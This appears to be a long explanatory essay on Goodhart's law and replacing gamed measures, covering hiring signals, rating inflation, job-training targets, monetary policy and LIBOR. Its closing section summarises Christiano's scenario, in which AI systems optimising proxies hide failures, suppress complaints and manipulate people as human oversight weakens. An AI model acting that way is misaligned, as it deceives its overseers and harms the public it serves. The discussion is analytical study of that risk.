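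Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested what an AI interview adds to a résumé. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting reports. Of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw them, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know about the reports, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by the other recruiters. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Passing another interview also isn't the same as doing the job well, and two of the authors are affiliated with micro1, the company that runs the AI interviews.

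The most encouraging result is about junior candidates, who have little work history. Aka and colleagues used older data from the company to predict who would pass the final interview. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, a prediction based on conventional information ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. For more senior candidates, it rose less, from 78% to 86%. A signal like this could help newcomers who don't yet have a reputation.

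But the interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and about three-quarters of invited applicants never completed it. Aka and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of screening from firms to applicants. In Spence's model, such a burden is useful if it is lighter for better candidates. Completing the interview seemed to signal motivation, since those who finished were somewhat more likely to have a new job five months later, even if they had failed the interview.

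Making applications more demanding may also deter good candidates. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned over 3,000 job applicants to different kinds of interview. As Aka and colleagues summarize the results, requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out. Good candidates may have other offers and be less willing to do an interview assessed by AI.

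Employers could let applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, but their choice then becomes a signal. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

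## What happens to the signals that replace gamed ones

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores when cover letters became less informative, but those scores can become less informative too. The optimistic argument describes a single switch from a gamed signal to a better one. If the better signal also loses its value, users will need another, and the fourth premise will have to hold each time.

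### A private rating that became public

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) describes a large online labour market that ran something close to an experiment on what happens to replacement signals. When a job ends, employers on the site publicly rate the worker from one to five stars. The average rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. (Filippas and colleagues say in their introduction that this took six years, but the data they plot cover more than nine.) Ratings also rose in all four other online marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

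Employers may simply have been happier, perhaps because the site had become better at matching them with workers. To distinguish greater satisfaction from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues used the written comments that accompany the stars. They fitted a statistical model to 1,492 early comments to predict ratings from their wording, then applied it to later comments. The predictions show roughly how many stars an employer with the early standards would have given.

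Between early 2006 and early 2016, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. Greater satisfaction explains about 0.3 stars of the rise, and the remaining 0.6, or 68%, looks like inflation. A model fitted to a larger set of comments from a later period gave an estimate of 57%. Filippas and colleagues also compared identical sentences, such as "would not recommend", in comments from 2008 and 2015. The ratings accompanying the later ones were 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the total increase between those years.

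These estimates depend a good deal on the method. In a 2017 draft, Filippas, Horton and Golden attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to inflation. In the published version (2022), they say only that inflation accounts for "much of" the increase. If employers' comments also became more generous over time, all of these figures are too low.

The site tried to get more honest answers by asking employers privately. It first asked them whether they would hire the worker again, and 28% of those who answered "definitely not" had publicly given the same worker four or more stars. From June 2014 it asked for a score from 0 to 10 that neither the worker nor other employers would see. Over the next ten months the average private score fell slightly, while the public ratings for the same jobs rose.

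In March 2015 the site announced that it would start showing employers each worker's average private score. Employers still answered the same question, but their answers could now affect a worker's next job. The site updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so that workers couldn't tell who had given them which score. Even so, the scores began to rise at once, although the comments suggested that employers were about as satisfied as before.

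At first, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by only about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, so employers could probably still learn something from the new score. But the gap was widening by 0.011 points a month. At that pace, the average score would rise from about 9.1 to the maximum in about seven years. This projection assumes a steady rate based on little more than a year of data, and inflation may slow near the top, as it did with the stars. The site had no control group of workers whose private scores stayed hidden, so the evidence of inflation depends on the comments being a stable guide to satisfaction.

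### Why employers hide bad results

Most of the inflation in these ratings comes from the raters, and the workers they rate only benefit from it. Filippas and colleagues explain this with a model in which each job goes well or badly and the employer gives a good or a bad rating. Employers get a benefit *b* from being honest. A bad rating reduces the worker's next wage by Δ*w*, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. After a bad job, the employer will still give a good rating if *c*Δ*w* is at least *b*.

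Suppose a successful job is worth $100 to an employer. Half of the workers succeed 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The penalty for a bad rating, in dollars, is then

Δ*w* = 4/(0.3 − 0.09*p*),

where *p* is the share of employers who report bad results honestly. If all of them do, a worker with a good rating can expect about $76 for the next job and one with a bad rating about $57, a penalty of $19. An employer who values honesty at $5 but feels half of the worker's loss will hide the bad result, because reporting it would feel like losing $9.50.

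If nobody reports bad results, a good rating is worth only $70, because it no longer distinguishes its holder from the average worker. The penalty for a bad rating then shrinks to about $13. The same employer would still hide a bad result, but an employer who feels only 30% of the worker's loss would start reporting it.

So in this version lying becomes less tempting as it spreads. That doesn't fit well with another part of the explanation, Filippas and colleagues' argument that ratings keep rising because any given rating harms the worker more over time. This can happen only on a scale with more than two steps. Four stars was above average in 2007, but by 2016 it was a warning. An employer who wanted to spare a mediocre worker could give four stars in 2007 but had to give five in 2016.

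Fear of retaliation seems to explain only a small part of the inflation. Neither side could see the other's public rating before giving its own, and the site made private scores hard to trace, yet both kinds of rating inflated. Filippas and colleagues therefore suspect that people inflate ratings out of guilt. If they are right, ratings should inflate less when a bad one doesn't hurt a particular person. Ratings of products and films do tend to be lower and more varied, and some have fallen over time. A study by Proserpio and Zervas, which the paper cites, found that guests on one travel site left fewer bad reviews after hotels began replying to them.

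A replacement for the stars would thus have to remove employers' reason for inflating them. The private score did so only while it did not affect hiring, so employers choosing a worker got nothing from it during the ten months when its ratings were most candid. Filippas and colleagues see "an inherent tension between ratings being consequential and ratings being informative".

Filippas and colleagues also estimate how much information the star ratings had lost. Differences between workers explained about 68% of the variation in ratings in early 2007 and about 30% by 2016. The estimate assumes that workers' true quality varied as much at the end of that period as at the start. They think that raising the maximum rating or adding categories would help only for a while.

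### Measures that run down without gaming

Signals also need replacing for reasons besides gaming. In 1994 Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described what they called the performance paradox, in which a measure gradually loses its connection with performance. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, explain the four processes that Meyer and Gupta held responsible.

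In *positive learning*, performers actually improve, until nearly everyone scores well. *Perverse learning* is gaming, as described so far. For instance, the British health service agreed that nobody should wait more than two years for an operation. The wait was counted from a patient's first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed the consultations. In *selection*, better performers replace poor ones, which leaves a group with similar scores. In *suppression*, people ignore differences in performance.

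Positive learning and selection involve no gaming, but they can weaken a signal about as much. In the earlier worked example, a score that nobody gamed predicted 80% of the variation in quality. If the weaker performers improve, so that the variance of quality falls from 1 to 0.25 while the noise variance stays at 0.25, the score predicts only 50% of the variation, close to the 47% that gaming produced.

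A user who notices only that the score has become less useful can't tell which of these has happened. The difference matters because after positive learning, the underlying good has improved. If performers improved because they were being measured, dropping the measure might undo that.

Measures can also fail because circumstances change. Van Thiel and Leeuw report that the Dutch police were solving a falling percentage of crimes while arresting, prosecuting and punishing more offenders. One reason was that more offenders were committing crimes in groups, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. Wiebrens and Essers, who studied the figures, concluded that the indicator was at fault and needed replacing.

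In *The running down of performance measures*, Meyer (2003) argues that improvement in a measure usually shrinks the differences between performers, whether or not performance itself has improved. Managers therefore have to keep examining their measures and finding new ones. Encyclopedia.pub cites Meyer and Gupta for the claim that new metrics tend to be only weakly correlated with the ones they replace.

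A weak correlation between the new measure and the old one is partly a good sign. If the old measure no longer separates good performers from bad, a new one that ranked them the same way as the old one would be no help. But users also can't check the new measure against the old one, because the correlation would be weak whether the new measure was closer to the underlying good, measured some other aspect of performance, or measured very little.

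### Twenty years of job-training targets

One American government department replaced its measures several times, and the later ones seem to have been better. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, studied a federal job-training programme for poor and unemployed people. More than 620 local centres ran it, and those that exceeded their targets got somewhat larger budgets.

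The training was meant to raise trainees' earnings over their working lives above what they would have earned without it. Measuring that increase properly is slow. A randomized trial at just 16 of the centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor instead relied on proxies, chiefly the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme.

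At first, centres could decide when that day was. They kept unemployed trainees on their books, in some cases for two or three years after their last contact. Under a law passed in 1982, the department therefore told centres to remove anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

Centres then learned to use the 90 days. If trainees had jobs on the last day of training, centres typically removed them that day, before they could lose those jobs. Centres removed other trainees as soon as they found work, and the rest when the 90 days ran out. If centres had instead reported everyone's status at the end of training, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower.

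The centres also timed when they recorded unemployed trainees as failures around the end of the financial year. Suppose a centre has a target of 64% and some unemployed trainees still on its books. If its rate so far is 65%, it gains by keeping them on until the next year. If its rate is 80% or 40%, it does better to remove them now, because they won't affect this year's bonus and would count against the next one. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the data, and it is hard to see how it could have helped any trainee. The centres that did this most also raised trainees' earnings the least. Courty and Marschke infer that gaming used up resources, although less effective centres may also have had more reason to game.

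In 1990 the department began measuring employment and earnings over the three months after trainees left. It also dropped a measure of the cost per trainee placed in a job, having concluded that it discouraged longer training. Vendors of expensive classroom courses had also lobbied for this change. Of the eleven managers who answered Courty and Marschke's survey question about tracking trainees, nine said their centres now did so until the three months ended. One centre called trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, then stopped. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or urged employers to keep trainees on until the deadline.

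Courty and Marschke suspect that this only shifted the centres' attention to a date three months later. But it was probably still an improvement. Choosing a convenient date for the paperwork does nothing for trainees, whereas childcare and a phone call can help them keep a job for thirteen weeks, and some will presumably stay longer. The centres were still aiming at the measure, but to raise it they had to do something closer to the programme's purpose.

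Under another law, in 2000, the department extended the period to six months, surveyed trainees and employers about their satisfaction, and compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme. The earnings comparison was meant to discourage enrolling people who would have found good jobs anyway, a practice called cream-skimming. But it also has a weakness, because people often sign up after their earnings have fallen, and those earnings would have partly recovered without training.

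Courty and Marschke conclude that officials were learning from experience and that gaming strategies "need not persist". Their conclusion is a judgment about the design of the later measures, since no trial shows that trainees gained more under them. Progress was also slow, and the measures adopted in 1990 stayed largely the same for ten years.

Goodhart's 1975 warning applies even to measures that worked well in the past, so officials couldn't have avoided the trial and error by choosing those. Marschke and Courty's *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* models this problem by assuming that designers learn how people will game a measure only after introducing it. The model predicts that a measure's correlation with the true goal will change once the measure is in use.

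One of their proposals might have stopped the manipulation of dates altogether. The department could check each trainee's employment on a random day within a long period, much as tax authorities audit people at random. A centre that didn't know the day would have to try to keep its trainees in work throughout the period.

### The proxy treadmill

The biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig coined the term *proxy treadmill* for a cycle in which performers game a signal, users raise, alter or replace it, and performers then game the new version. In *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), they argue that this cycle can arise whenever the two sides' interests conflict, and their main example is pregnancy.

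A mother's body ends some pregnancies early. In evolutionary terms, she can gain from ending one that is unlikely to produce a healthy child, since she can then put her resources into another. The embryo nearly always gains from continuing. According to McCoy and Haig, this conflict led to an arms race over a hormone.

1. A pregnancy continues only if the mother's ovary keeps producing progesterone. Luteinizing hormone, which comes from her pituitary gland, stimulates the ovary to do so.
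2. Embryos came to produce a closely related hormone, chorionic gonadotropin (CG), which has the same effect. Healthier embryos could presumably make more of it, so the level of CG became a proxy for an embryo's quality.
3. Some embryos had mutations that made CG last longer in the mother's blood. If the hormone lasts twice as long, the same rate of production maintains twice the level. These embryos seemed healthier than they were, at no extra cost.
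4. Mothers evolved to respond less to CG, or to contribute less of their own hormone, so an embryo needed a higher level to survive.
5. Embryos evolved to produce still more. The amounts in human pregnancy are now so large that one researcher has called them "heroic".

John and colleagues use this case to illustrate three effects of the treadmill. It causes *instability* because each side keeps responding to the other. It also causes *escalation*, as with the rising levels of CG, and *elaboration*, in which signals become more complicated or new ones are added, as when mutations changed the hormone's structure.

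Biologists have reconstructed this history from present-day genes and hormones. *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* proposes a different explanation for CG, though both explanations could be true. Horses and primates evolved CG independently, which supports McCoy and Haig's case. Similar things seem to have happened with signals that are easier to observe. Female tanagers, a family of colourful songbirds, may have preferred red males because the pigment was a sign of good health. *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* describes tiny structures in the males' feathers that make them look redder without extra pigment.

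A gamed signal can become informative again without being replaced. Dwarf mongooses leave scent marks, and a higher mark suggests a larger animal. Some mongooses do a handstand to reach higher. The height of a mark is misleading while only some of them do this, but McCoy and Haig point out that it becomes a guide to body size again once they all do, just as grades would still rank students correctly if everyone added the same number of points. Every mongoose then has to do a handstand, though the extra effort doesn't make any of them larger.

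Replacement is harder in this setting because old signals tend to stay in use. A female bird who stopped caring about long tails might have short-tailed sons, whom other females would reject. She does better to keep the old preference and add a new test. McCoy and Haig call the leftover signals "aesthetic residue" and compare the problem to the one Princeton faced when it tried to lower its grades alone. John and colleagues note that universities have likewise added extracurricular activities to grades when judging applicants, so applicants now need both.

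The Department of Labor had an advantage over birds and universities because it alone set the targets, so it could drop the cost measure for every centre at once. Signals are more likely to accumulate when many users choose independently.

John and colleagues describe two kinds of signal that stay informative when people try to game them. Performers can't inflate the first kind, because it depends directly on the underlying good. The second kind inflates but stays informative, as in Spence's model. John and colleagues also suggest that competition at a higher level can limit gaming, as when a firm whose managers chase the wrong numbers goes bankrupt. Other proxies fail completely, as the rat tails did in Hanoi. McCoy and Haig hold that honest assessment is possible as long as the examiner stays ahead of the people trying to game it.

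### What users get for the trouble

Repeatedly replacing gamed signals can be worthwhile even if every new one eventually fails, because users benefit from each signal while it is still reliable. The benefit depends on how long that period lasts and how many resources a replacement requires.

Suppose a new signal predicts 80% of the variation in quality at first, then loses ten percentage points a year until it levels off at 47%, the figure for a gamed but sensibly discounted score in the worked example. If it replaces an old signal that is already at 47%, users gain 33 points at first, and that gain shrinks to zero over 3.3 years. The total gain is about 54 point-years, where a point-year is one extra percentage point for one year.

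If finding and introducing a replacement costs users the equivalent of 20 point-years, they do best to replace the signal every two years. Each signal then predicts 70% of the variation on average, or 60% after allowing for the cost. If a replacement costs the equivalent of 80 point-years, they do better to keep the old signal and discount it. Faster gaming also weakens the case for replacement. A signal that lost 20 points a year would yield only about 27 point-years in total, so replacement would be barely worthwhile even at the lower cost.

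In practice, signals lose their value at very different speeds. The private rating might have taken seven years to become useless, while tailored cover letters lost much of their value within months of a new tool's arrival. The decline may also come early, as the public star ratings rose by 0.53 stars in 2007 alone, nearly half of their total increase by 2016.

Users can sometimes keep a signal informative for longer by relying on it less, but then they also get less use out of it. A platform might reasonably keep one rating private so that it can at least tell when the public ones no longer mean much.

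The calculation leaves out the burden on performers, and so do the users in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. McCoy and Haig give the example of automated accounts on Twitter. Each time the site's software adds a test of whether an account is human, the bots must fake another signal and the software must check it, and neither can safely ignore the old tests. Performers who never gamed anything also have to keep up. A healthy embryo that could easily have passed the original test, for example, needs far more hormone to pass the current one.

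## When a change of signal restores the underlying good

Once the Department of Labor began checking whether trainees still had jobs three months after leaving, some training centres started paying for childcare. The new measure was still a proxy, but raising it required something closer to real help. The fifth premise of the optimistic argument is that a better signal generally draws effort back to the underlying good in this way. But a signal can predict well without redirecting effort, because performers respond to it in whatever way is easiest for them.

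### When a rule can reward real effort

Suppose a teacher wants students to study but sees only their marks on a test and a project. An hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour spent memorizing likely answers adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of hired help adds 5 points to the project only. Each student has a fixed number of hours and wants the highest total.

Neither the test nor the project, used alone, gets students to study again. If only the test counts, memorizing beats study by 3 points to 2. A teacher who notices this might replace the test with the project, as the optimist expects, but students would then hire help, which beats study by 5 points to 2.

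Counting the test and the project together can make study the best use of a student's time. If each project point is worth *w* test points, an hour of study earns 2 + 2*w*, an hour of memorizing earns 3 and an hour of hired help earns 5*w*. Study earns more than memorizing when *w* is above one half, and more than hired help when *w* is below two thirds. The table shows what an hour of each activity earns at different weights. Its last column covers more effective help, which adds 7 points to the project.

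| Weight on the project | Study | Memorizing | Help that adds 5 | Help that adds 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 3.15 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

If help adds 7 points, no weighting of the two marks makes study the best choice. Suppose a student gives up an hour of study and tries to earn the same marks through memorizing and help. With the weaker help, this takes 40 minutes of memorizing and 24 minutes of help, or 64 minutes in total, so study is the quickest way to raise both marks together. With the stronger help, it takes 40 minutes of memorizing and about 17 minutes of help, or about 57 minutes in total. The student can use the remaining three minutes to raise the total mark further, however the teacher weights the two marks.

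Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove that this test is exact. If some mix of other actions produces at least the same observable gains with less effort, no rule that rewards higher marks will get students to study at all. If no such mix exists, some weighted sum of the marks will get them to spend all their time studying. In the example, the condition is

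2/3 + 2/*h* ≥ 1,

where *h* is the number of points an hour of help adds, so the limit is 6. More elaborate scoring rules don't widen the possibilities. If any rule that rewards higher marks can do the job, a weighted sum can do it too.

Real effort can therefore be the better strategy even if gaming is more productive on every measure, as long as real effort raises several measures at once. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics partly because they are harder to game together. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. If good work raises all seven equally and lawyers have to game each one separately, good work can be the better strategy even if gaming is up to seven times as productive on any one criterion. But if the same partners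 judge all seven, a lawyer who charms them might raise all seven scores at once.

The teacher also has to know how productive each activity is, which varies between students. If some have parents who can pay for the stronger help, no weights will get those students to study, though a weight of 0.6 works for their classmates. Students' beliefs also matter. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to performers who don't fully understand the scoring rule or what affects their scores. In the example, students who wrongly thought that memorizing added 4 points an hour would never study, because 2/4 + 2/5 is only 0.9.

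Hiding the rule does not reliably prevent gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out a good deal about it from the decisions they see, and that secrecy gives insiders an advantage. A rule whose result students could not affect would stop the gaming, but it would also give them no reason to study.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Suppose a software company finds that its best engineers have contributed a lot to open-source projects. It starts to favour applicants with many contributions, so applicants contribute more. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use this case to show that two explanations can fit the same data. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case the rule improves the applicants, or good engineers may already contribute more, in which case the rule only increases the number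 of contributions.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule causes as the average change in the underlying good when people respond to the rule. A rule encourages improvement if that change is positive, and gaming otherwise. They prove that anyone with a general method for finding rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes, and common sense is an unreliable guide to causes. For instance, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality isn't a good way to raise productivity, even though it sounds like one.

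It would be natural to conclude that users should reward only the causes of the underlying good and never its effects. But a test score is an effect of learning, and changing the mark on a paper teaches nobody anything, yet tests do make people study. Miller and colleagues explain this with an example in which the rule looks only at an effect. Suppose that raising learning by *x* points and the score by *z* points costs a student

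*x*²/2 − *xz* + *z*²,

and that each point of score is worth 1 to the student. The middle term means that learning makes the score easier to raise. The student's best choice is to raise both by one point, so learning improves although nobody rewards it directly. Without the middle term, the student would raise the score by half a point and learn nothing.

A rule can also push people away from something that is good for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about a tool that predicts risk to children partly from a family's use of public services, such as food stamps. Families might avoid that help for fear that the tool will label them high-risk. The tool's predictions could be accurate on past data, which come from families who had no reason to avoid the services.

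To predict which applicants will do well, an employer needs only records of earlier applicants. To find out whether a signal makes applicants better, the employer would have to compare people who faced it with similar people who didn't. Few employers have a reason to do this, since most of the benefit would go to other firms and to the applicants. The fifth premise can therefore fail without any user of the signal noticing.

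### The part nobody measures

Even a rule that rewards real effort rewards only effort that can be measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder under such a scheme. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they thought test-based pay would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

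Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows when the critics are right. If the test measures basic skills without error, the best bonus for an extra hour spent on them is

the value of that hour − (the value of an hour on the unmeasured task × the hours displaced).

Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 to the school and an hour on creative thinking is worth 15. If each extra hour on basic skills takes 0.2 hours from creative thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 3 = 7. If it takes 0.8 hours, the best bonus is 10 − 12 = −2, so the school would ideally pay teachers less for higher scores. But teachers could then lower scores on purpose, so in practice the school should offer no bonus. The bonus should be larger than 10 only if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking.

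In the extreme case, an hour on either task is equally tiring but only one task is measured. Any bonus then moves all of teachers' effort to the measured task, because they gain nothing from the other. A test of basic skills that was more accurate or harder to fake wouldn't help. Any new signal that leaves out part of the underlying good will take effort away from that part, unless the measured and unmeasured work help each other.

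This suggests that dropping the signal without replacing it could allow recovery, a possibility the optimistic argument overlooks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some amount of work and will divide it as their employer asks if no task pays more than another. That may be true of many teachers, but it is less clearly true of students, who at Wellesley seem to have studied less when their first-semester grades stopped counting.

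Another option is to give performers a stake in the unmeasured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from fast-food chains, where franchisees, who run their own stores, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties. Managers of company-owned stores usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profits. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the store run down, but franchisees who did so would reduce the value of their own business. The difference fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but it doesn't show that the stores are better run as a result. It is also hard to see how a school could give teachers a similar stake in their pupils' curiosity.

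### Users who have to survive

Firms can't easily ignore a signal that has stopped working, because it affects their profits. The optimist's best support is what John and colleagues call the proxy cascade, in which outside pressure on an organization limits how far its internal proxies can drift. In their example, a company that wants profits judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by how many calls they make. Staff can raise that number by keeping calls short, even when a longer conversation would have led to a sale. Revenue and then profits would suffer, so managers have a reason to change the measure. If they don't, the company may eventually go bankrupt, which would also end its use of the bad measure.

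John and colleagues contrast this with a story, probably invented, about a Soviet factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made millions of flimsy ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made a single enormous nail. Customers could not refuse to buy either product, so the factory could survive by scoring well on a useless measure.

The cascade supports the fifth premise best when the user of a measure benefits from the performer's effort. A sales manager needs staff to sell more, so a measure that merely identifies the best salespeople isn't enough. An employer hiring graduates may need only to identify the best ones. An employer who picks badly will lose out to competitors, but competition gives that employer little reason to care how the other applicants spent their time as students.

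Selection is also slow and rough. Wells Fargo judged its staff by how many products they sold to existing customers, and Thomas and Uminsky report that employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. The bank survived, so a large firm with other sources of profit can apparently survive a badly gamed measure for years.

The more basic limit is that markets select for profit, which is a proxy for what benefits society. A company can have excellent internal measures and use them to pollute more efficiently. John and colleagues also describe companies that profit by exploiting the signals their customers rely on. For example, the body uses sweetness as a proxy for nutritional value, and fast-food companies can make money by selling sweet food with little nutritional value. The cascade then keeps everyone in the company working towards a goal that conflicts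 with the customer's.

In other fields, selection can make things worse. Braganza discusses a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath in which laboratories that publish more are more likely to pass on their methods. Less rigorous methods produce more papers, so they spread, even though no scientist in the model deliberately changes methods to get ahead. These laboratories are under strong pressure to survive, but their survival depends on the proxy, the number of papers they publish. A cascade helps only if whatever selects the users is closely tied to the underlying good.

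### From money-supply targets to inflation targets

The episode that gave Goodhart's law its name ended with a replacement that worked fairly well. Britain began publishing targets for the growth of the money supply in 1976. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) describes the episode from the viewpoint of a junior economist in a Bank of England group that reported to Goodhart.

Margaret Thatcher's government raised the Bank of England's main interest rate from 12% to 14% in June 1979 and to a record 17% that November. In April 1980 it announced money-supply targets for several years ahead. Three months later it cut the rate by one percentage point, although the money supply was still growing faster than the target allowed, and in November it cut another two points. Ministers had decided that policy was tight enough despite the money figures. Critics blamed the policy for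 worsening a recession. Lightfoot, a former Treasury adviser, recalls that the finance minister Nigel Lawson abandoned the targets in a 1985 speech and made the inflation rate "judge and jury" instead. According to Hotson, though, the government kept publishing money targets until 1987.

Measures of money were easy to evade. Financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, according to a reference book quoted on the University of Cambridge website. If a measure counts one kind of deposit, a bank can offer another that works much the same way. Most banks probably did this to attract business and paid no attention to the target. Financial deregulation in the early 1980s also disrupted the link between money and spending.

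Hotson adds that Britain's targets were never based on a stable relationship. In 1977 two of the Bank's economists reported internally that they could find no simple equation for the broad measure the government was targeting. Hotson thinks the targets served mainly to restrain government spending. The British case is a weaker example of Goodhart's law than its fame suggests, because part of the trouble was a poor choice of proxy.

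New Zealand adopted the first modern inflation target in 1990, and Canada, Britain and Sweden followed by 1993. King (2025), a former governor of the Bank of England, describes the results in *Inflation targets*. Canada had inflation above 6% when it set out to reach 2% by the end of 1995. The large Western economies kept average inflation near 2% for almost three decades, until the pandemic.

A central bank can't lower inflation by relabelling a deposit. As long as someone else compiles the price index honestly, the bank can do little to improve the figure except slow the rise in prices, which is close to what people wanted from the money targets. In this respect the replacement met Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition about as well as any real measure could.

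The new target probably wasn't the only reason inflation was low. The United States didn't adopt an explicit numerical target until 2012, yet its inflation was also low for most of this period. King attributes the success largely to changes in how central banks made and explained their decisions. The Bank of England, for example, began to publish regular inflation reports, and after 1997 an independent committee set interest rates and published its members' votes. King also says that inflation was relatively easy to keep down in the 1990s and early 2000s.

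After the pandemic, inflation rose well above the 2% target, peaking in 2022 at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. The jump in food and energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine was part of the cause, but King also blames central banks for assuming that inflation would return to 2% because that was the target. They had largely stopped looking at the money supply. In 2021 broad money grew at an annual rate of more than 26% in the United States, and growth peaked at over 15% in Britain and nearly 13% in the euro area.

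If King is right, central banks should have given the old signal less weight rather than ignoring it. It may have become more useful once nobody was targeting it, just as the score in the earlier worked example became more useful when users gave it less weight. Other economists, including Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, explain the inflation differently.

The inflation target also left out financial stability. Low and stable inflation did not prevent the banking crisis of 2007–08, and King asks whether the pursuit of stable prices allowed it to develop. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured tasks, though central banks might have missed the danger under any target. King proposes letting them depart from the inflation target for a while if this reduces the risk of a crisis. That would protect financial stability, but it would also make it harder to tell a justified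 exception from a failure to control inflation.

### From LIBOR to actual transactions

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to measure how much large banks paid to borrow from one another. Mortgages, company loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Each day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow. When the panel had sixteen banks, LIBOR was the average of the middle eight estimates.

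Leaving out the highest and lowest estimates limited how far one bank could move the average, but it didn't remove the temptation to try. Suppose the highest of the eight estimates that count is 0.08 percentage points above the highest of the four that are too low to count. If the bank that gave the higher estimate lowers it to the bottom of the list, the previously excluded estimate replaces it in the average, which falls by 0.01 percentage points. That is worth $250,000 to a trader whose profits depend on the three-month rate for $10 billion. Changing the estimate takes no effort, and there may be no real loan to check it against.

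Banks did this to help their own traders and, during the financial crisis, to make themselves look healthier than they were. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million over attempts to manipulate LIBOR and a similar European rate. Even a better policed panel would have had few loans on which to base its rates. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that for one of the published rates, the banks on the panel made only fifteen loans of a suitable size in the whole of 2016.

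The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from real overnight loans backed by government bonds. By the time the dollar LIBOR panel closed in June 2023, these loans totaled more than a trillion dollars a day. Anyone who wants to move the rate has to lend or borrow large sums at a bad price.

A trader also has much less to gain from moving a single day's rate. Many contracts use an average of SOFR over the period of the loan, so moving the rate by 0.01 points on one day would be worth only about $2,800 to the trader with $10 billion at stake. Trying to move it by lending $50 billion for one night at 0.01 points below the market rate would cost about $14,000 and might not work.

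Replacing LIBOR with SOFR gave users a rate they could trust again, but SOFR measures something different. SOFR loans are backed by government bonds, so the rate barely reflects how risky lenders think the banks are. In a crisis, banks' own borrowing can become more expensive while SOFR falls, which hurts a bank whose customers pay interest tied to SOFR. LIBOR was meant to protect banks against this, but there were too few unsecured loans to banks to support an equally reliable replacement that did the same.

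Inflation targeting replaced a proxy with something much closer to the underlying good, whereas most LIBOR users accepted a different, measurable quantity. Manipulation was no longer profitable, but the banks had no neglected work to return to, because an honest estimate had never taken more effort than a false one.

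## Whether replacing failed measures can keep AI systems on course

When central banks replaced their money-supply targets, they could look at prices to see how well the new target was working. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which people keep replacing failed measures but gradually lose the ability to tell whether the replacements work. The optimistic argument is meant as a response to this fear.

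### Christiano's scenario

The first part of the post depends on a distinction between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that succeed. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

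Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with measurable goals than with others. People will try to use it for the others too, by building proxies for them. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first, better policing might be the easiest way to do both. But Christiano expects that the system would eventually do it by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating residents.

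For a while, people cope much as the optimist predicts. They see that a proxy has failed, improve it and forbid the worst abuses. But as the whole system becomes more complicated, repairs become too hard for people to reason through, so they leave those to trial and error as well. They then need another proxy to score the repairs.

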